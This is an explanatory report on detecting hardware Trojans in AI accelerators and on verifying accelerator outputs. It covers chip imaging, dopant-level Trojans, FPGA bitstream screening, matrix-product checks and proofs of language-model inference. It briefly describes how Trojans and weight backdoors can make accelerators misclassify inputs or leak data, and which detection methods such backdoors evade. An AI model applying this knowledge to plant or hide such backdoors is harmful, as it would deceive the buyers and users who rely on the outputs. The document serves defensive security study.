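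The most complete public test of this method is by Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They worked in four steps:

1. Mill and etch away the silicon from the back of the chip. The cells are in the bottom layer, so this exposes them without removing the metal wiring above.
2. Photograph the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope in thousands of overlapping images, and stitch these together. One chip took 4,225 images.
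3. Align the result with the layout. Stitching errors distort the picture slightly, so the software has to stretch the layout's coordinates to fit.
4. Cut out the picture of each cell and check it against the layout.

The last step relies mainly on vias, the small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. If the software finds vias where the layout has only a filler cell, someone may have added logic there. To look for replaced cells, the software compares each cell's picture to that of another cell with the same label. Both pictures come from the suspect chip, so the tester doesn't need a golden chip.

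The researchers had working chips from an earlier project but couldn't insert Trojans into finished silicon, so one group changed ten cells at random positions in each chip's design files. A second group then searched for the mismatches between the files and the chips without knowing where they were. The comparison should work equally well whether the change is in the file or the chip.

| Manufacturing process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
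|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometers | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nanometers | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nanometers | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nanometers | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The group found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip. There were also 517 false alarms, few enough to check by eye. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* rounds them to 500 among more than 1.5 million standard cells, a cell count that probably excludes filler cells. Dirt caused some of the false alarms, and on the 28-nanometer chip a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

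These results are encouraging for accelerators, because most published accelerator Trojans need extra logic, and the group found all 16 added cells. The Trojan in the commercial accelerator core was reported to take up 0.24% of the chip. At that proportion, a Trojan in a million-cell chip would have about 2,400 cells, and a tester would need to notice only one to become suspicious.

Replaced cells are a greater concern. The group found all 18 on the three older chips, but with so few trials the true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The changes were also random, whereas an attacker could choose ones that are hard to see. Finally, pictures of the cell layer don't show how the wiring above connects the cells. To check that, a tester has to remove and photograph the metal layers as well.

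### Better algorithms and smaller processes

The researchers published their images and altered design files as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, and others have since improved on their result. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each cell type, they combined 50 examples by majority vote, which removes most dirt and noise. They then matched each cell to the type it most resembled.

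This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study missed. It also reduced false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometers and from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometers. But at 65 nanometers, it misclassified bright spots in the images as vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six before. An engineer spending ten seconds on each would need about 14 hours to check them all. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together, since they fail for different reasons. They developed and tested their method on the same four chips, so its performance on a new chip is uncertain.

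They also found that some cells with different functions have identical via patterns, a problem that better software can't solve. The 28-nanometer library had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometer libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometer library had none, although some pairs came close. If a foundry swapped the two cells in an identical pair, this kind of image would show no difference. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had suggested that a cleaner laboratory and a specialized microscope would improve detection. Those changes should help with dirt and noise, but not with these pairs.

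Designers can avoid most of the problem by excluding the lookalike cells in their design software. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types from a 28-nanometer design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but the design would contain no lookalike for it to replace. A company that designs its own accelerator can take this precaution, but a buyer of finished chips cannot.

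Public evidence about newer processes is scarce. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, the recovery of a circuit's design from the finished product. Only four of the papers on chips covered processes of 22 nanometers or below, and none covered the type of transistor that manufacturers introduced around 2022. Buyers therefore can't assume that the 2023 detection rates apply to an accelerator made on a recent process.

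Data volume and imaging time may be bigger obstacles than the microscopes themselves. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025), a trade magazine, published images in which a multi-beam electron microscope resolved individual vias on a 10-nanometer chip. But smaller features require far more data. According to ASM International, a professional society for materials engineers, images of one layer take up 4.9 gigabytes for a 130-nanometer chip and 1.25 terabytes for a 14-nanometer one. The regions that Puschner's group checked were only 1 to 2 square millimeters. At the same speed, a chip with 100 times the area of the 28-nanometer chip would occupy a single microscope for five months.

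Machine learning might speed up the analysis, but *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) points out that any one organization would struggle to prepare and photograph enough chips to train a good model. Karadağ and colleagues note that models trained on one chip also tend to do poorly on others because materials, shapes and image quality vary so much.

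### What a match proves

This method destroys every chip examined, so a tester can check only a few of a buyer's chips. One sample may be enough if the foundry altered the masks, because every chip made from them has the change. Sampling is much less reliable when only some chips are infected. If one chip in ten has a Trojan, five random samples would include an infected chip only 41% of the time, and it would take 29 samples to reach 95%. Nondestructive methods exist, but Dorschel and colleagues report that X-ray imaging at the necessary resolution has so far required a particle accelerator, and that infrared imaging isn't sharp enough.

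A mismatch between the chip and its design doesn't prove that the chip contains a Trojan. Foundries routinely add small pieces of metal or other material, called fill, to empty areas so that the layers come out even. In a comparison described by ASM International, these pieces showed up as differences from the original layout. An engineer has to confirm that each difference is harmless.

The biggest limitation for an accelerator buyer is that the layout itself may contain a Trojan. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of backdoors, and Dorschel and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious third-party IP. Comparing the chip with its layout would therefore miss a Trojan that a vendor put in its own core, as the supplier does in HAMLOCK.

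Without a trusted layout, the tester has to reverse-engineer the chip, as Warnecke and colleagues discuss, by photographing every layer, recovering the netlist and searching it for malicious logic. The images need to be nearly perfect, because one misread connection changes the recovered circuit. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, and that almost all netlist-analysis algorithms assume an error-free netlist.

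### Changes below the visible layout

A foundry can also alter a transistor without moving any of its visible parts. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts, and each region of a transistor needs the right type of dopant, n or p. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), which extends a 2013 conference paper, describes Trojans that change only the dopant type of existing transistors. The team inserted these Trojans into two security circuits, one based on the random-number generator in some Intel processors.

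All the wiring layers of such a chip look correct. Becker and colleagues therefore concluded that their Trojans resist most detection methods, including detailed optical inspection and comparison with a golden chip.

The claim about inspection was too strong. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopant types through an effect called passive voltage contrast. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves it positively charged. Regions that can draw replacement electrons from the surrounding silicon lose most of this charge and look bright, while the others stay charged, pull some of the escaping electrons back and look dark. The dopants determine how easily replacement electrons can flow, so changing their type changes the brightness.

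The researchers tested this on a 180-nanometer chip whose designers had used the same principle legitimately, to hide a circuit's function from competitors. The four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon looked almost the same under an optical microscope, but the researchers could tell all four apart with the electron microscope.

The extra work is considerable. The tester has to expose and photograph the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors. Telling all four combinations apart takes up to four times the usual magnification, and so up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that an AES core would need 77 images at the lower magnification, which implies up to about 1,200 at the higher one. An accelerator can be many times larger than an AES core.

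Engineers still use passive voltage contrast to find manufacturing faults, and *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes a way to prepare cleaner samples for it. But Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging the dopants of an entire chip to be costly and hard to do evenly, and they recommend it only where the required assurance justifies the expense. Dopant changes are best treated as detectable in principle, but not by an ordinary cell-by-cell comparison.

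### Checking an FPGA's bitstream

Photographs of an FPGA's circuitry show the same logic blocks, wiring and configuration memory whatever design the customer loads. Comparing them with the manufacturer's layout, if the manufacturer supplies it, might reveal that a foundry altered the FPGA. The photographs can't reveal anything about the accelerator design, which most FPGAs load from a separate memory chip each time they start.

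The easiest way to check a bitstream is to compare it with one built from clean RTL. The two can differ even if neither contains a Trojan, but a company that has clean RTL can load its own bitstream instead of the delivered one.

A buyer without clean RTL has to work backward from the bitstream to a netlist. If the bitstream is encrypted, the buyer first needs the key. Manufacturers rarely disclose which bits control which parts of the FPGA, so researchers work out the format by building many small designs, changing one element at a time and noting which bits change. Software can then read the function of each logic block from its bits and trace the connections between blocks.

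Karadağ and colleagues compared 16 studies of bitstream formats. Several reported 100% accuracy, but sometimes on a circuit as small as a 3-bit adder. Fourteen of the 16 covered FPGAs from AMD (formerly Xilinx), and eight relied on an AMD design tool that has been obsolete since 2013. For practical use, the reviewers recommend two open-source projects, Project X-Ray and IceStorm, neither of which is complete. The gaps could matter a great deal for accelerators, because they do much of their arithmetic in the FPGA's built-in multiplier blocks, which are among the features that make complete recovery difficult.

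### Recognizing malice in an unknown circuit

Even a perfect netlist doesn't show which parts are malicious. It has no comments, signal names or module boundaries. A counter that goes up by one with each inference could be the trigger of a Trojan like the one in *FINN-Tro*, or it could record how many jobs the device has done. To tell which, a reviewer has to trace what the counter affects and know what the accelerator is supposed to do.

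Software can help with the early stages, such as grouping gates into registers and identifying adders. But Karadağ and colleagues found that researchers have proposed only manual expert analysis for the final stage, which is working out what a recovered algorithm is for.

Some researchers try to classify the bitstream directly, without the netlist. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues, 2026) describes BLADEI, a tool that treats the file as a string of bytes. One part of the tool examines a 4,096-byte segment for telltale sequences, and another calculates statistics such as how often each byte value occurs. The tool needs neither the source code nor knowledge of the file format. On a PYNQ-Z1 board, screening one file took about 16 seconds.

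BLADEI achieved an F1 score of 0.91 on 1,383 bitstreams, and in one test it detected 127 malicious files and missed seven. However, all the bitstreams came from 23 Trust-Hub benchmarks, which the researchers rebuilt many times with different layout settings, and the tool identified each file's circuit family almost perfectly. Like other detectors trained on Trust-Hub, it may therefore have learned to recognize the host circuits instead of the Trojans.

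The labels may be unreliable too. Krieg found that some Trust-Hub Trojans disappear during synthesis, so a bitstream labeled malicious might contain no Trojan. Stahle-Smith and colleagues have not yet tested whether an attacker could disguise a bitstream to evade the tool.

Trust-Hub has no accelerators, but BLADEI could be tested on them directly, because *FINN-Tro* describes clean and infected accelerators built for the same model of board. Until someone runs that test, a clean result from BLADEI is weak evidence that an accelerator has no Trojan.

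## What can a buyer check while the accelerator is running?

A buyer can check an accelerator's answers as it produces them, which may catch a Trojan that every earlier test missed. A check during use only has to detect a wrong result, whatever caused it, while a tester before deployment has to create the trigger condition, by luck or by design. For example, a Trojan that activates after ten million inferences will do so after about four days on a device that processes 30 images per second, and a check on the next wrong answer could expose it.

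The simplest check is to recompute some answers on a trusted processor, with the exact software copy that a buyer would use for testing before deployment. If the buyer rechecks a random 1% of answers and the Trojan corrupts 100 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 63%. If it corrupts only one, the chance is 1%. A buyer who can't tolerate a single misread stop sign has to check every answer, so the check must take much less computation than running the network again.

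### Redundant processing elements

Redundancy means doing the same calculation on more than one circuit and comparing the results. In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski tried two versions of it on three small image classifiers that read traffic signs. They first simulated a Trojan in one processing element at a time. The Trojan made almost no difference in some parts of the accelerator, but in the worst case it caused the network to misclassify every image. They therefore protected only the kinds of element where a Trojan did the most damage.

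Sun and colleagues' first design has three copies of each protected element and a voter that passes on the majority result. If one copy is altered, the other two immediately outvote it, so the wrong value never reaches the next layer. The design added 6% to 10% to the circuit's area on an FPGA. They report that protecting every element this way would have added 99%, which seems low for two extra copies of everything.

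The second design shares two extra elements among many working ones. In each clock cycle, a controller picks one working element, gives its inputs to the two extra elements and compares the three results. If the working element disagrees with the majority, the controller replaces it with a spare. This added only about 0.3% to the area, but an altered element can produce wrong results until the controller checks it. Checking every element took 52 to 148 cycles, depending on the network, which is less than a microsecond at 200 MHz. However, the controller can detect an altered element only if the element is producing errors when checked, so it would probably miss a payload that corrupted a result for only one cycle.

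| Accelerator | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| No active Trojan | 4% to 9% |
| Trojan, no protection | 100% |
| Trojan, first design | 9% to 14% |
| Trojan, second design | 5% to 14% |

Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows which elements the first design protects and alters a different one, so this design doesn't fully restore accuracy. The second design covers more elements because adding one to the rotation needs no extra circuitry. Some of the differences are uncertain because one of the two test sets had only 180 images, so five percentage points is nine images. The choice of what to protect is also based on only one kind of payload for each part of the accelerator, and other payloads might do their damage elsewhere.

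### Copies from the same source

Both designs assume the attacker works at the integrator or the foundry and can alter only one element. Sun and colleagues suggest adding more copies to counter an attacker who can alter more. They do not address dishonest IP vendors, and instead advise buyers to use only trustworthy ones.

Adding more copies of a processing element doesn't help against a dishonest vendor. If the vendor's RTL for the element contains a Trojan, every copy has it, including the spares. The copies receive the same inputs, so they can all produce the same wrong output in the same cycle, and voting won't catch the error. The voter is also part of the vendor's design, so it could contain a Trojan too.

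A buyer could instead run the same network on accelerators from two unrelated vendors. This should work well against HAMLOCK, whose altered weights still classify marked images correctly on clean hardware. When the first accelerator gave the attacker's answer, the second would give the right one. But the buyer would have to pay for two accelerators, and a mismatch wouldn't show which one was wrong. Unless both rounded numbers the same way, the buyer would also have to decide how large a difference to ignore. The comparison could also miss a Trojan in a core that both vendors had licensed from a third company.

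### Checking a matrix product

Most of an accelerator's work is matrix multiplication, and a checker can verify a matrix product without repeating it. Let *A* hold a layer's weights and let *B* hold the activations for a batch of inputs, one input per column. The accelerator returns *C*, which should equal *AB*. The checker picks a random vector *r* of 0s and 1s and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

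This test, Freivalds' algorithm, needs little computation because it only multiplies matrices by vectors. For *n* × *n* matrices, it takes 3*n*² multiplications, compared with *n*³ for ordinary matrix multiplication. When *n* is 1,000, that is three million multiplications instead of a billion.

Suppose *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the accelerator returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible vectors:

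| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |

The wrong entry is in the second column, so the test catches it whenever the second number in *r* is 1. The test catches any error in *C* for at least half of all vectors *r*. If a column of *C* contains a wrong entry, switching that column's number in *r* between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two sides of the equation, so the difference can't be zero both times.

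A wrong product therefore passes one test with probability at most 1/2, and *k* independent tests with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for twenty tests. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) uses this bound to check hardware benchmarks. Unlike the odds of finding a trigger, the bound doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is or how small the Trojan's circuit is.

### What the matrix test requires

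The checker has to run on hardware the buyer trusts, because a checking circuit inside the vendor's core is no more trustworthy than the rest of the core. It also has to choose *r* unpredictably, after the accelerator has returned *C*. If the Trojan's designer could predict that *r* would be (1, 0), *C* could pass even if its entire second column were wrong.

The checker also needs the matrices *A*, *B* and *C*, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that an auditor without them can't run the test. A buyer who has the weights should use their own copy as *A*. The returned product should then fail the test if a Trojan swaps weights inside the accelerator, as the one in the commercial Xilinx core does. But the checker can't examine intermediate products if the accelerator passes data directly from layer to layer.

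Rounding is another obstacle. Many accelerators reduce each sum to 8 bits before writing it to memory, and the rounded values no longer satisfy the equation. The checker needs the full sums or a different method. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) proposes a method that checks a matrix product together with the rounding that follows it.

As in a software comparison, integer results must match exactly, while floating-point results need a tolerance. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) sets its tolerance by measuring untampered runs on a graphics processor. A buyer who distrusts the accelerator would need untampered runs from another source, which is the golden-reference problem again. Errors near the tolerance are also easy to miss. The test in *Kernel Contracts* (2026) caught 48% to 83% of errors right at the threshold.

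*Kernel Contracts* also measured how long ten tests take on each matrix product. When run one at a time, the tests took 2 to 29 times as long as the multiplication for small matrices, but 3% to 12% as long for matrices with at least 16,384 rows. Combining the ten tests into one operation made them 6 to 17 times faster on one chip.

### One input at a time

The saving disappears if the accelerator processes one input at a time, as it often does in a camera or chatbot, because *B* then has a single column and the test repeats the whole multiplication.

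Since the weight matrix *A* doesn't change, the checker can pick a secret random vector *s* and compute *sA* once, in advance. For each new input *x*, the accelerator returns *y* as its result for *Ax*, and the checker compares (*sA*)*x* with *sy*. If *A* has 1,000 rows and columns, each check takes 2,000 multiplications, instead of the million needed to recompute *Ax*. *Slalom*, which splits a network between trusted hardware and a faster untrusted device, prepares a secret of this kind. According to *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), reusing the secret gradually leaks information about it.

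Merbaum and colleagues do without the secret by checking a few randomly chosen outputs. They first apply an error-correcting code, which spreads a single error across many positions, so even a small sample is likely to include an affected position. Without the code, the sample could easily miss one wrong value among thousands. The preparation uses only public data, and anyone can verify it.

In one system, a trusted laptop or desktop computes the nonlinear steps of a language model and checks the matrix products that an untrusted server returns. With the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, the laptop produced 7 to 15 checked tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33. Neither machine could have run the model alone, and the server did almost no extra work.

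A device with a trusted processor and an untrusted accelerator could divide the work the same way. The accelerator would have to return the result of every matrix product to the processor, and the processor would have to compute the nonlinear steps fast enough to keep up. An accelerator that runs the whole network internally doesn't allow this.

### Proving a whole inference

An interactive proof can cover the whole network without showing the checker every intermediate result. The accelerator returns an answer, then responds to a series of random challenges. If the answer is wrong, the accelerator will almost certainly fail one of them. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) applied this idea to neural networks run on an untrusted cloud server, and described their system, *SafetyNets*, as the first of its kind.

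Their main tool is the sum-check protocol, which verifies a long sum without adding it up. For example, the accelerator might report that the values of *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 3*x*₁*x*₂ add up to 9 over the four cases in which each variable is 0 or 1.

1. The accelerator adds up the two cases for *x*₂ and sends the resulting formula, *h*(*x*₁) = 7*x*₁ + 1. The checker confirms that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
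2. The checker picks a random number, say 4, and calculates *h*(4) = 29. The accelerator now has to show that *g*(4, 0) + *g*(4, 1) = 29.
3. The accelerator sends *g*(4, *x*₂) = 13*x*₂ + 8. The checker confirms that 8 + 21 = 29, picks another random number, say 3, and gets 47.
4. The checker calculates *g*(4, 3) directly. The result is 47, so it accepts the sum.

If the accelerator had reported 10, it would have needed a false formula in step 1 to match that total. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give a wrong value at a randomly chosen point. The error would then carry through to step 4, where the checker does its own calculation. In practice the numbers come from a huge range, and a sum of about a million terms needs only 20 rounds.

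SafetyNets starts with the network's output and works backward. Each use of the protocol turns a statement about one layer's output into a statement about its input, until the checker reaches the original image, which it already has.

The protocol handles only addition and multiplication, so Ghodsi and colleagues replaced the usual nonlinear function, which sets negative numbers to zero, with squaring. They also replaced the step that picks the largest value in a region with one that adds the values. The checker computes the final nonlinear layer itself. A buyer would need to train a network specifically for this system, but on handwritten digits and speech the altered networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

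Generating the proof added about 5% to the server's running time, and checking it was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network. The chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a billion. However, these networks had only three or four layers, and the speedup came from checking batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs together. The checker rejects the whole batch if even one answer is wrong.

Lee and colleagues describe a "verifiable ASIC", a chip designed on the same principle, with proofs for matrix multiplication and nonlinear activations. The design reduces the overhead by exploiting zero values and reusing the convolution circuits, but the proofs still require extra circuitry. The vendor has to build in that circuitry, because a buyer can't add it to a finished accelerator. But the buyer doesn't have to trust it, because a Trojan there would almost certainly produce a proof that fails.

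### Proofs for language models

Recent systems prove inference for much larger networks without replacing their nonlinear functions with squaring. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) did this for GPT-2, an early and small language model. In November 2026, two systems did it for models that companies might use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the output of models with about 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4.

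Both convert the model to integers and handle nonlinear steps with tables. For an exponential, for example, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table, rather than calculating the exponential inside the proof. This works for any function, but a long text needs many lookups. Solberg counts about 700 billion for a text of 16,384 tokens.

| Study | Proving time, relative to inference | Proof size | Checking time |
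|---|---|---|---|
| Ghodsi and colleagues | About 0.05 times | Under 8 KB | 8 to 82 times less than inference |
| Solberg, 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times | About 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| Anthropic | 70 to 95 times | About 19 MB | About 21 seconds |

Pogorelec (2026) reports the overhead for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg gives the proof size, and Merbaum and colleagues give the checking time. A FlashProve proof covers one token by default, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply, including where it stops.

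Exactness also reduces accuracy somewhat. Sable's integer version of one model gave the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

These systems produce proofs for users who distrust an AI service, but the proofs would also expose a wrong answer caused by a Trojan in the service's hardware. They would not expose a backdoor that is entirely in the weights, because the hardware would still be computing the network correctly.

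Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens on a high-end graphics processor, so a car can't wait for such a proof before it brakes. A buyer could still audit some decisions afterward by proving them. *Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by proving only randomly chosen sections of the computation, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. *NANOZK* likewise proves each layer separately. But sampling weakens the guarantee. If a Trojan corrupted one of 64 sections and the buyer checked eight at random, the chance of catching it would be one in eight.

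### Reordering inputs and weights

Changing the order of an accelerator's calculations may stop some Trojans from activating. A weighted sum has the same total in any order, as long as each activation keeps its own weight, but the running totals can differ. For example, 4 × 2 + 5 × (−1) + 1 × 3 has running totals of 8, 3 and 6, while the reverse order gives 3, −2 and 6. A Trojan triggered by a running total of 8 followed by 3 would not activate in the reverse order.

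Lee and colleagues describe a defense that shuffles the pixels and blocks of an image and randomly remaps the pixel values. The defense hinders triggers that depend on a pattern in a certain order or place, but not triggers that check only for a certain value. Reordering also would not affect a Trojan that counts inferences. Shuffling pixels interferes with the network too, because convolution layers rely on which pixels are adjacent.

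The researchers who built the Trojan in the Xilinx core suggest reordering the weights that the processor sends to the accelerator, so that the Trojan could no longer identify which weights to replace. They note that this would not detect the Trojan, which would remain in the circuit and could activate if the buyer stopped reordering.

The buyer could also use reordering as a test by running each input twice, in two different orders, and comparing the results. With integers, the totals should match exactly unless a sum overflows, so any other mismatch would point to a fault. This doubles the computation, and the test would miss a Trojan that corrupted both runs in the same way.

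### Leaks

Output checks do not detect a Trojan that leaks secrets without changing the accelerator's outputs. An accelerator with the Wi-Fi Trojan that Barbaza and colleagues built would pass a majority vote, any number of matrix tests and a complete proof of inference, because all its answers are correct. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their redundancy designs have this limit. Lee and colleagues conclude that buyers also need checks for effects other than wrong outputs, and favor combining functional and side-channel testing while relying as little as possible on detection circuits inside the chip.

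Leaks carried by a language model's random choices of tokens are an exception. Sable derives those choices from a number the user supplies, so an attacker can't change a token without making the proof fail. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check these choices.

But each of Sable's proofs, unlike FlashProve's, reveals a small part of the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights, and therefore recommends the current version of Sable only for models whose weights are already public.
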